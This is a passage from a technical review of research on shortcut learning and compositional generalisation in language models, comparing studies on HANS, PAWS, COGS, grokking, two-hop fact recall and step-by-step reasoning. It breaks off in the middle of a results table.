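However, a smaller difference does not always mean that a model has learned the right rule. After six epochs, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the pairs where that was correct and 56.5% of those where it was wrong. It no longer gave that answer for nearly every pair, but it could still barely tell the two kinds apart. Its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from 50% to 53%, while RoBERTa-base's rose from 55% to 87%.

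The gains were smaller on the other tasks. On paraphrases where the shortcut fails, RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 9.3% to 21.9%. ELECTRA-large, another pretrained encoder, rose from 23.9% to 42.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. When ELECTRA judged whether a question was answerable, the extra epochs improved its accuracy on the difficult items by only about one point. In a version of the task where models marked the answer in the passage, ELECTRA relied on the shortcut less after longer training, but RoBERTa relied on it slightly more. Bandel and colleagues suggest that some models may adopt the shortcut and begin to drop it before the first epoch ends.

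Bandel and colleagues did most of this work about two years before publishing it, and they note that their models and training runs were small by 2022 standards.

### What a few hundred counterexamples can do

MNLI contains some evidence against the overlap shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that in 727 of its 393,000 training pairs (about 0.2%), the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. In the Quora data, 247 pairs (about 0.07%) use the same words but are not paraphrases.

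Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 epochs. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT-base averaged 62.5% on HANS over five runs, compared with 53.8% in earlier work with shorter fine-tuning. The same network without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

To test whether the counterexamples caused the gains, the researchers removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, but removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clearest cases, the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

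The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT needed more than 15 epochs to bring its training error on them close to zero. On new counterexamples, its accuracy levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for MNLI as a whole.

Rare counterexamples can have most of their effect late in training, and a calculation shows why. In standard fine-tuning, the pressure an example puts on the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose counterexamples make up 0.2% of the data and *p* stays at 5% for them. When *p* is 60% for all other examples, the counterexamples supply about 0.5% of the total pressure. When *p* reaches 99.9% for the others, the counterexamples supply about two thirds. If there are no counterexamples, the late pressure comes from whatever else the model still gets wrong, such as ambiguous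 reviews, which it may end up memorising.

Models need more training examples to learn PAWS than HANS. Long fine-tuning raised BERT-base's score on PAWS only from 33.5% to 36.1%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The 247 counterexamples in the Quora data may therefore be too few for PAWS, however long training lasts.

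The removal experiment strongly supports the first half of the reconciliation, but it doesn't test the second half, because Tu and colleagues did not report whether training for more epochs made models worse after the counterexamples were removed.

### Gains that early stopping hides

Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out in-distribution data no longer improve. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed that this can hide most of what a network would eventually learn, though the Transformers they tested were not pretrained.

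Csordás and colleagues ran Kim and Linzen's COGS code without early stopping, which raised accuracy on the generalisation test from 35% to 65%. Kim and Linzen had gained about as much by raising the number of examples per word from 1 to 100. With other changes to the training settings, including the scale of the word vectors, accuracy reached 81%.

In-distribution accuracy was already close to 100%, so it could not show these gains. In some runs, early stopping would have selected a network with less than half the generalisation test accuracy that the run reached by the end of training.

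Csordás and colleagues found a similar effect on PCFG, a dataset of commands for copying, reversing and otherwise editing lists. Training for about 237 epochs instead of 25 raised accuracy on new combinations of commands from 72% to 87%, and on longer sequences from 50% to 65%. Their methods barely helped on the hardest splits of Google's film questions, where mean accuracy was 20%, compared with 19% in earlier work.

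They also warn against using the loss, the error score that training minimises, to decide when to stop. On COGS and the film questions, loss and accuracy on the generalisation test both rose during training. A network can give more correct answers while becoming more confident in its remaining mistakes, which can dominate the loss.

### Combining facts long after memorising them

The longest delays occur in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using invented facts that combine like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". In this example, the network would have to give the birth year of Barack's wife without writing out the intermediate step.

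The researchers trained a GPT-2-style Transformer from scratch on all 40,000 single facts. They set aside 5% of these facts so that the network would see them only on their own, and trained it on a sample of the combinations of the other 95%. They then tested two kinds of unseen combination:

- **Both facts had appeared in other combinations.** The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but had reached at most 9.2% on these items by then. It became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps.
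- **Both facts had appeared only on their own.** The network had made no progress after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the success by comparing how much each solution has to store. In that run, the training set held 7.2 combinations for each single fact available for combining, or about 274,000 combinations. A network that memorises everything must store all of these plus the 40,000 single facts. One that works in two steps needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. When the ratio was 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7% accuracy before it had fitted its training data. Adding more facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

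The failure comes from where the network stores its facts. It looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but training doesn't push it to store a fact there if that fact never appears as a second step. On a task that required comparing two people's ages, the network could look up both facts in the lower layers at the same time. It eventually solved those comparisons, even when they used facts it had seen only on their own.

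He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used a Transformer whose layers share weights, so facts stored for one step are available for the other. The network solved combinations of facts it had seen only individually, but its accuracy took about a million training steps to stabilise. When the researchers added training combinations that showed each of these facts in both positions, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps, so more informative combinations could replace much of the extra training.

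A late rise in accuracy did not always mean that a network had learned to work in two steps. In another run, He and colleagues added combinations in which the facts appeared only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, but the intermediate answer did not appear in the network's middle layers. After further training on new facts, this network memorised them but could not combine them with old ones. Even the networks that did work in two steps failed when the second step needed a new fact.

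### Whether counterexamples decide the outcome

Grokking does not fit the proposed reconciliation neatly. Memorised answers are correct for every training item, so training contains no counterexamples to them. The two-step solution replaces memorisation because it is more efficient.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a more direct problem. One of its tasks was to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the same answer on the training questions, so the data contained no direct counterexample to the wrong rule.

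Early stopping gave mean accuracies below 40% on this task and below 50% on a similar one about verb tenses. Mean accuracy reached about 80% after 300,000 training steps. The improvement occurred mainly in networks of medium depth, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the networks' success on questions to practice on a related task, which had taken the place of counterexamples. The networks also had to copy statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. When the researchers left out the copying task, or kept only statements without such clauses, none of the 50 networks learned the right rule in 300,000 steps.

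The table compares the designs of these studies with their results.

| Test | Evidence against the wrong rule in training | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| HANS (Tu and colleagues; Bandel and colleagues) | Rare counterexamples | Helps, though BERT-base remains weak |
| PAWS (the same two studies) | Even rarer counterexamples | Helps less |
| ALSQA (Bandel and colleagues) | Not measured | Mixed, mostly small |
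| COGS (Csordás and colleagues) | Mostly indirect, from other words | Helps |
| Two-step facts (Wang and colleagues) | None against memorising | Helps only if the facts appear in other combinations |
| Questions (Murty and colleagues) | Indirect, from copying | Helps at medium depth |
| Yelp grid (Fang and colleagues) | None | Helps at first, then hurts |

A broader reconciliation fits these results better. Long training seems to help when something, such as counterexamples, a related task or a penalty on large weights, makes the intended rule the better solution overall. In the Yelp grid, none of these clearly favours the matching rule over the text-only rule.

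But the Yelp result has other possible explanations. With batches of 32, one epoch takes 375 weight updates on Yelp (*K* = 3,000) and about 12,300 on MNLI. Ten epochs on Yelp therefore involve less than a third as many updates as Bandel and colleagues' shortest training run. The harm on Yelp may come from repeating a small dataset as well as from the lack of counterexamples. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues' network went through its data more than a thousand times before it generalised.

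The decline on Yelp may also be partly due to chance. It might not appear in every training run, because Qin and colleagues found that some networks switched back and forth between the right and wrong rules while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect.

A model may keep a shortcut even after its score improves. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses small two-layer networks that can use either an easy misleading feature or a harder one with the structure of XOR. The easier the misleading feature, the longer the networks took to learn the XOR feature. In experiments, the networks kept the misleading feature even after learning the XOR feature, with separate groups of units for each. If fine-tuned language models behave similarly, longer training may add a better rule without removing the shortcut.

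### Fine-tuning length in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often find that models do best on unfamiliar tasks when training stops early. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked language models during fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Accuracy on tasks unlike the training data often peaked early and then fell, while in-distribution accuracy kept rising. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), a similar analysis, reports one peak about 20% of the way through fine-tuning. In *EvoLM* (2025), a model with one billion weights did best on unfamiliar tasks after two to four epochs, although its in-distribution scores rose until about the eighth.

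*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers a possible reason. It examines which combinations of words influence a model's output and finds that fine-tuning removes unhelpful patterns only very early, for example in the first 1,000 steps. Later training mainly adds patterns that fit the training examples too closely.

Other recent results support longer training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, cites two 2026 studies in which training on reasoning examples for too few epochs substantially reduced performance. It also describes one study in which accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell and then recovered, and another in which accuracy rose and then fell. The survey suggests that differences between the test tasks may explain the conflict.

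These studies give only indirect evidence about shortcuts. A model can get worse on unfamiliar tasks because it has lost skills from pretraining, even if its training data contain no shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) controls the bias more directly by training Llama 3 models on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contain a misleading pattern. The higher share often but not always lowered accuracy.

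Researchers could test the reconciliation directly by varying both the share of counterexamples and the length of training. They could add counterexamples to the Yelp grid at rates of 0%, 0.1% and 1%, keep the training set the same size, and continue several runs on each version well past the point where in-distribution accuracy peaks. If the reconciliation is right, COOD accuracy will eventually fall in the version without counterexamples and keep rising for longer in the others. The added counterexamples would have to use different reviews from the COOD test. The test would then measure how well the models extend a few examples of a combination to new texts.

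## Why models recombine parts in some tasks and not in others

The widest gap in Fang and colleagues' results is between Yelp, where COOD accuracy was 71% to 84%, and MNLI, where it was 13% to 46%. The amount of data cannot explain this gap, because they used the same grid and the same number of examples for both datasets. They conjecture that recombination works when a model can infer the label directly from fragments of the input, which it can do more often in reviews than in inference problems.

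One easy test of the conjecture would be to separate the MNLI items whose second sentence alone reveals the class, for example through a negation word, from those that require comparing the two sentences. If the conjecture is right, models should do much better on COOD items in the first group than in the second.

A stricter test would build both tasks from the same pairs of reviews. One task would be to classify the sentiment of the second review, and the other to classify whether the second review is more positive than the first, less positive or equally positive. The words, lengths and templates would be identical, so a difference in performance could only come from the need to compare the reviews. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from benchmarks that contain both easy and hard cases.

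### New words and new structures in COGS

COGS has 21 kinds of test case, with 1,000 items each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure, but the model was not trained on that combination, such as "hedgehog" as an object. In the other three, the structure itself is new. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) fine-tuned T5 and BART on COGS. In *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022) tested two parsers, which build the formula through an explicit tree. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct.

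| Model | Modified subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases | 18 word cases | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 35 |
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 | 79 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 83 |
| AM parser with BERT word vectors | 78 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| LeAR parser | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The AM parser trained on the larger version of COGS, with 100 examples for each controlled word. A model that solved every word case but no structure case would score 86% overall. This explains why Orhan's pretrained models all scored between 82% and 85%.

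Sentence length does not explain why models score zero on sentences with modified subjects. "The cake on the table burned" is no longer than the training sentences, in which phrases like "on the table" modify only objects.

Yao and Koller also had the models label each word's part of speech, a much simpler task. T5 again scored 0% on modified subjects. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it put a verb label after the first noun, as in a typical training sentence, and wrote two labels too many. A lookup table that gives each word its most common label scored 92% on these sentences.

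This result counts against a broad reading of Fang and colleagues' conjecture. T5 could have read almost every label from a single word, but it reproduced a familiar sequence instead. The conjecture may still hold for classification, where a model chooses one label rather than writing a sequence.

The AM parser shows that new structures are not harder for every learner. It assigns each word a graph fragment and predicts a tree that connects the fragments. Fixed rules then assemble the result. With the standard training set and no pretraining, one version averaged 75% on the structure cases and 61% on the word cases, the reverse of T5's pattern. It still got only 26% of modified subjects right. When it failed on words, its formula was typically correct except for a wrong symbol, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog".

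### How the output format made COGS harder

T5 did well on new structures when Yao and Koller had it answer English questions about the COGS sentences instead of writing formulas. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the formulas. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced this difficulty to details of the formulas that don't affect their meaning.

COGS formulas number each noun and verb by its position in the sentence. The cat is *x*₁ in "A cat rolled Lina" and *x*₃ in "Lina rolled a cat". Any consistent renumbering would express the same meaning, but an output counts as correct only if it matches the expected string exactly.

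Even the notation for numbers affected accuracy. The dataset writes each number as three symbols, an "x", an underscore and a numeral. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, a Transformer's accuracy on names used as objects for the first time rose from 74% to 92%, averaged over 20 runs. Recurrent networks did not benefit consistently.

Deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, so the test formulas contain numbers that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences into longer ones and renumbered the formulas, without adding deeper nesting. Accuracy on more deeply nested clauses and phrases rose well above the best published results. Length and unfamiliar numbers therefore caused much of the apparent failure with depth.

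The numbers mislead models on modified subjects. Phrases like "on the table" come late in the training sentences, so their nouns always have fairly high numbers. When Wu and colleagues moved the object to the front in 5% of the training examples with such phrases, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", the Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects rose from 0% to 19%.

Wu and colleagues then added phrases such as "painting the spaceship", which modified subjects as well as objects. Accuracy reached 83% when the formulas marked these phrases with the same label as "on the table", but only 25% when they used a new label. Numbering cannot explain this 58-point difference, because both versions varied the numbers in the same way, though Wu and colleagues mainly blame numbering for the original failure. The shared label probably helped because it showed that subjects can have the kind of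 modifier the test requires.

ReCOGS, a revised version of the COGS dataset, numbers the variables in its formulas at random and accepts any formula with the right meaning. It is harder than COGS overall because the original numbering contained useful clues. Transformers without pretraining averaged 4.5% accuracy on sentences with modified subjects, and recurrent networks averaged 13.4%.

### Whether the training data support the right answer

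Wu and colleagues also suggested that the test of modified subjects might be unfair. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) develops this argument by comparing that test with a task that is easy for models.

In the easy task, the name "Paula" appears in training only as a single word with its formula, and the test uses it as a subject or object. Other names, such as "Emma", appear in both roles during training, so the model can learn from them how to handle a name in either role. It then only has to infer that "Paula" belongs with the other names. The formulas for names all have the same form, which supports this inference.

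The hard task tests modified subjects. In training, phrases like "on the table" never modify a subject, so no training example helps here as "Emma" does with "Paula". The data fit both a rule that any noun can take such a phrase and a rule that only objects can.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the intended answer is therefore ambiguous at best. A learner that tracks where phrases occur has reason to prefer the narrower rule, so the data may even contradict the intended one. Real languages also restrict where some words can occur. English allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", so someone who has met an adjective only after "is" cannot know whether it can also go before a noun, as "sleepy" can and "asleep" cannot.

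#### Removing the evidence from the easy task

Jabbar and colleagues trained a small Transformer from scratch. It got 92% of the easy items and 1% of the hard ones right on ReCOGS, compared with 98% and 0% on the original COGS.

They then gave "Paula" a formula shaped like that of a verb such as "sleep". Accuracy fell from 92% to 3% with "Paula" as a subject and from 81% to 19% as an object. The network had evidently relied on the formula's shape to group "Paula" with the other names.

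In another version, they restored the usual formula but removed every training sentence with a name as its subject. Accuracy fell to 22% for subjects and 40% for objects. This result supports the argument less clearly, because the score for subjects stayed well above the 1% on the hard task, and the score for objects halved even though other names still appeared as objects. Removing the sentences also made the training set smaller, which may account for part of both losses.

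#### Adding evidence to the hard task

To check what the sentences alone teach, Jabbar and colleagues trained a small, randomly initialized BERT-style network to fill in missing words in ReCOGS sentences. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to a word. For the missing preposition, surprisal averaged 0.89 in sentences like "Emma ate the cake … the table" and 5.35 in sentences like "The cake … the table burned". With natural logarithms, these are probabilities of roughly 41% and 0.5%. The network had learned not to expect a modifier after a subject, without being trained on any formulas.

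Yao and Koller instead concluded that BART's decoder, which writes the output, failed to use the sentence structure available from the encoder. They had found that a classifier could recover this structure from the encoder's internal vectors. Both findings could be right, because BART's pretraining text contained many modified subjects and the small network's training data contained none.

Pretraining can supply evidence that the fine-tuning data lacks. T5 scored 76% on modified subjects after fine-tuning on ReCOGS, while a network without pretraining scored 0%. Jabbar and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to pass the test because T5 came out a year before COGS, so its pretraining did not include COGS formulas.

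However, T5 had learned the same English from pretraining when it scored 0% on the original COGS. Pretraining seems to have resolved the ambiguity only once the training examples and the output format let T5 use this knowledge.

In the last experiment, Jabbar and colleagues added training sentences in which phrases with "beside" modify subjects, while phrases with "in" and "on" still modified only objects. Accuracy on modified subjects rose from 4% to 87%. The model could now treat "in" and "on" like "beside", just as it treats "Paula" like "Emma", so the hard task had become one of the easy kind. The table compares accuracy on modified subjects across all these attempts.

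| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, COGS | 0 | Wu and colleagues |
| With some objects moved to the front | 19 | Wu and colleagues |
| With "painting the spaceship", new label | 25 | Wu and colleagues |
| With "painting the spaceship", shared label | 83 | Wu and colleagues |
| Transformer, ReCOGS | 1–4 | Jabbar and colleagues |
| With "beside" phrases on subjects | 87 | Jabbar and colleagues |
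| T5, COGS | 0 | Yao and Koller |
| T5, ReCOGS | 76 | Jabbar and colleagues |

Jabbar and colleagues report one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs, but the largest differences are far too big for these omissions to matter much.

#### The comparison with people

Kim and Linzen defended the test by pointing to children, who probably do not hear modifiers in every position but still learn a general rule. Kim and Smolensky (2024) sought experimental evidence of this kind of generalization by teaching adults a small artificial language in which adjectives modified only objects during training. When a scene required a modified subject, participants produced one significantly more often than chance.

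Jabbar and colleagues reply that these adults already knew at least one language, so they resembled a pretrained model more than a network trained from scratch. To stop participants from copying English, a second experiment used a type of meaning that English does not allow with subjects. But the artificial language was too simple to show whether participants had that meaning in mind or one that English allows, such as "the broken circle hit the triangle".

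The reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't settle what people would do if they had only the COGS sentences. The hard task can still show whether a learner prefers general rules to narrow ones, as people may, but a low score on it isn't evidence that the learner ignored what its training data showed.

### How far different tests agree

If recombination were a single ability, different tests of it should rank models in much the same order. Sun and colleagues ranked six modelling approaches on each of 18 ways of splitting four datasets. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.22, so, ignoring ties, two tests agreed on which of two approaches was better about 61% of the time. Repeats of the same test had a correlation of 0.76, or about 88% agreement.

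Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached a correlation of 0.7. T5 and BART scored within five points of each other on COGS, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 got 95% and BART 0.4%.

The source of the data mattered slightly more than the type of generalisation. The correlation averaged 0.38 between splits of the same dataset made by different methods, and 0.32 between different datasets split by the same method. It averaged only 0.16 between tests of longer sequences, although these might seem to measure the same thing in every dataset. The correlation was higher between splits of human-written data (0.54) than between splits of artificial data (0.22). However, the human-written data came from only two datasets, both of questions to translate into database queries, so the similarity of the tasks may explain the higher correlation.

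Replacing familiar words with invented ones had a small and uneven effect on how closely the tests agreed in ranking six approaches. Among the splits that Sun and colleagues changed, the average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but excluding SCAN, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66. They conclude that controlling the words makes results more consistent, but a rise of 0.03 is weak evidence with so few approaches.

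The low agreement makes it risky to describe a model as good or bad at recombination in general. It also makes the gap between Yelp and MNLI less surprising, since those tasks differ at least as much as many of these benchmarks do.

### Facts stored in a model's weights

In COGS and SCAN, the input contains all the parts to be combined. A two-step question such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" leaves out the friend's name, so a model that answers immediately has to retrieve the name from its weights. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and the friend is the bridge between the two facts.

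Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, built a controlled version with 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000 and kept each person's friend and enemy in that person's group.

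They then pretrained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on biographies of everyone, each written in five wordings. For one group only, they added text that combined two facts. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the networks on questions about three quarters of this exposed group, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

#### Nine ways of adding composed text

The added text came in ordinary sentences or in triples, a database notation that lists an entity, a relation and a value. It also either named or omitted the bridge:

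- **Sentence, bridge omitted:** "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford."
- **Sentence, bridge named:** "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford."
- **Triple, bridge omitted:** Marcus Halloway, friend's birth city, Ashford.
- **Triple, bridge named:** Marcus Halloway, friend, Delia Crane, birth city, Ashford.

A fifth type of text presented single facts as triples. The researchers tested nine formats made from these types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. In the table, "exposed" people are those whose questions the researchers kept out of fine-tuning.

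| Text added in pretraining | Exposed, one hop | Exposed, two hops | Unexposed, one hop | Unexposed, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge omitted | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Sentences, bridge named | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Triples, bridge omitted | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Triples, bridge named | 97 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Triples, both versions | 98 | 69 | 48 | 1 |
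| Sentences, both versions | 89 | 68 | 79 | 1 |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |
| All five types | 98 | 71 | 80 | 1 |

No format raised two-hop accuracy for unexposed people above 2%. Some formats also made the networks worse at recalling single facts about these people, probably because the composed text took up 70% of each training batch. This forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because even on questions where a network could recall both facts, its accuracy for unexposed people was 0% with every format.

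The success with exposed people may not be recombination either, because their composed text could state the answer outright. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" answers a later question about where that friend was born. Formats that linked Marcus directly to Ashford worked, but those that only gave both facts in sequence did not. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

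The researchers tested the nine formats only on networks with about 124 million weights. The GPT-2 and Llama-style designs gave similar results. Larger GPT-2 networks, with up to 774 million weights, also scored 1% on unexposed people, but the researchers tested them only without composed text. All the text was artificial, with just two relations between people and one mixing ratio per format.

#### Which kind of exposure matters

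In Wang and colleagues' grokking experiment, a Transformer could not combine two facts it had seen only on their own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design but tested the first and second facts separately. Its eight-layer Transformer eventually learned to use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a question, but never as the second, however long it trained.

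They too attribute the failure to the upper layers, which are never trained to look up facts that appear only on their own. The lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into output. When the researchers trained the upper layers directly on internal vectors for these facts, without any two-hop questions, accuracy improved substantially.

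Changing the network's design can help, but it helps less under ordinary language-model training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard Transformer answered almost none of them. Two networks that fed the bridge back in as if it were an input word answered nearly all of them when trained only on the answers. When networks of this type were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

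#### Larger models

Larger models sometimes combine stored facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts but could succeed with one invented fact and one real one. The real fact had probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, perhaps including some where it was the second step of a two-step inference.

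Models trained from scratch develop the ability to recombine parts late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on a simple two-hop question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Tests that use real facts have to rule out direct recall of the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training. For example, if many training texts mention both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, a model could name the country that hosted the Olympics in her birth year without using the year at all.

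*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, uses questions that combine facts less likely to appear together, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Direct recall is an unlikely explanation for many of these answers. The results are compatible with those of Karmim and colleagues, because well-known facts appear in far more varied contexts than facts about the unexposed people in that study.

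#### Facts given in the prompt

Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did not fail this way when the facts were in the prompt. This is probably because the bridge is then part of the input. If the prompt states that Marcus's friend is Delia and that Delia was born in Ashford, every layer can use the name "Delia". If the model has to recall these facts from its weights, it must form a representation of Delia early enough for a later layer to look up her birthplace, and that layer must have learned to do so.

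### Telling a failed model from an unfair test

A wrong answer is evidence of a failure to recombine only if something in the model's training favours the right one. When a network is trained only on COGS, nothing in its training clearly favours the intended rule about modified subjects. T5's score of 0% on the same items is stronger evidence of a failure, because its pretraining text contained many modified subjects. However, the output format made T5 less likely to draw on them.

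The training labels in the grid of texts and templates are ambiguous too, so the low COOD scores on MNLI don't show that BERT and RoBERTa ignored evidence in the fine-tuning data. But the Yelp grid is ambiguous in the same way, and the models mostly chose the intended answer there, so this ambiguity cannot explain the gap between the datasets. The cause must be the texts themselves or what the models learned about them in pretraining, which leaves Fang and colleagues' conjecture open.

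The unexposed people are a better example of a model's own failure. The GPT-2 networks knew the single facts about these people and had seen such facts combined for thousands of others, but they answered about 1% of the two-hop questions about them correctly. "Paula" was in a similar position, yet a small Transformer got 92% of the sentences with "Paula" as the subject right. "Paula" was in the input, whereas the GPT-2 networks had to retrieve the bridge from their weights and then use it to find another fact.

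## Whether written-out steps, reinforcement learning and separate contexts help

The GPT-2 networks that failed on two-hop questions had to find the bridge and use it before writing anything. A model that first writes "Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane" splits the task into two single-fact questions, which it can already answer. Writing out the step changes how the model answers without adding any combination to its training data. If such changes worked in general, models would depend much less on which combinations they were trained on.

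### Written-out steps

Writing out steps helps because there are far fewer kinds of step than combinations of steps. Six functions can be applied in 720 orders, but a step-by-step model only needs to learn the six functions and apply the next one to the string it has just written, so each step is familiar even when the order is new. This is probably why the step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues succeeded on new orders where direct models failed, though the step-by-step models did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions.

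Longer sequences are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake makes the answer wrong, a 50-step sequence succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated this effect from a failure to join familiar parts. They trained small Transformers to write the shortest route between two points on a grid map as a list of moves (north, south, east or west). The models did no reasoning before answering, but each move they wrote became part of the input for the next. They had learned the layout of every map from pretraining on random walks. The researchers then fine-tuned them on shortest routes from only one map.

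On the other maps, the models found more than 90% of the shortest routes when the routes were no longer than those in training. They did worse on longer routes, even on the map they had trained on. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two parts of familiar length and tested the parts separately.

| Length of route | Whole route right | Both parts right | Whole route right when both parts are |
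|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 moves | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| 31–40 moves | 53% | 80% | 59% |

The parts became only slightly harder as the routes grew, so most of the decline came from combining them. More elaborate searches for an answer at test time raised accuracy but did not remove the problem. The models needed some slightly longer routes in training.

In preliminary tests for *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, requiring models to report their intermediate results lowered their final accuracy. The researchers suspect that the requirement kept the models from reasoning freely.

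### A model that reads only the current subproblem

Written steps also give a model more text in which to find a shortcut. By the end of a long calculation, the model can use every earlier result, including those irrelevant to the current step. Yang and colleagues, who define shortcuts in terms of description length, tested whether hiding this text from the model helps.

The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary step-by-step model writes all of this in one growing text. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it and passes only the answer back. When it performs the final addition, it can read the original expression and the values 6 and 1, but not the 4.

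Let *x* be the full text so far and Π(*x*) the part that belongs to the current subproblem. The recursive model predicts the next word with a rule *g*(Π(*x*)), while the step-by-step model uses a rule *f*(*x*). The intended rule depends only on Π(*x*), so both models can represent it.

Yang and colleagues prove that hiding the rest of the text makes little difference on problems from the training distribution. A Transformer that reads everything can work out which subproblem is open and apply *g* to it. This takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of weights by at most a constant. The description of the rule and the upper bound on in-distribution error therefore grow by at most a constant factor, apart from a small fixed cost. More data can make up the difference. In the experiments, the recursive model reached high accuracy with fewer examples, but the step-by-step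 model caught up.

Outside the training distribution, the extra text can cause errors. Suppose the step-by-step learner finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that this rule must fail on at least one subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears without the surrounding text. If the rule gave the same answers without that text, it would be a fitting rule that reads only the subproblem, so it could not be shorter than every such rule.

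#### Longer calculations

The researchers trained both kinds of model, each a six-layer Transformer with about 11 million weights, from scratch on the same expressions. In one experiment, no training calculation was longer than 595 tokens when written out in full.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model (%) | Step-by-step model (%) |
|---|---|---|
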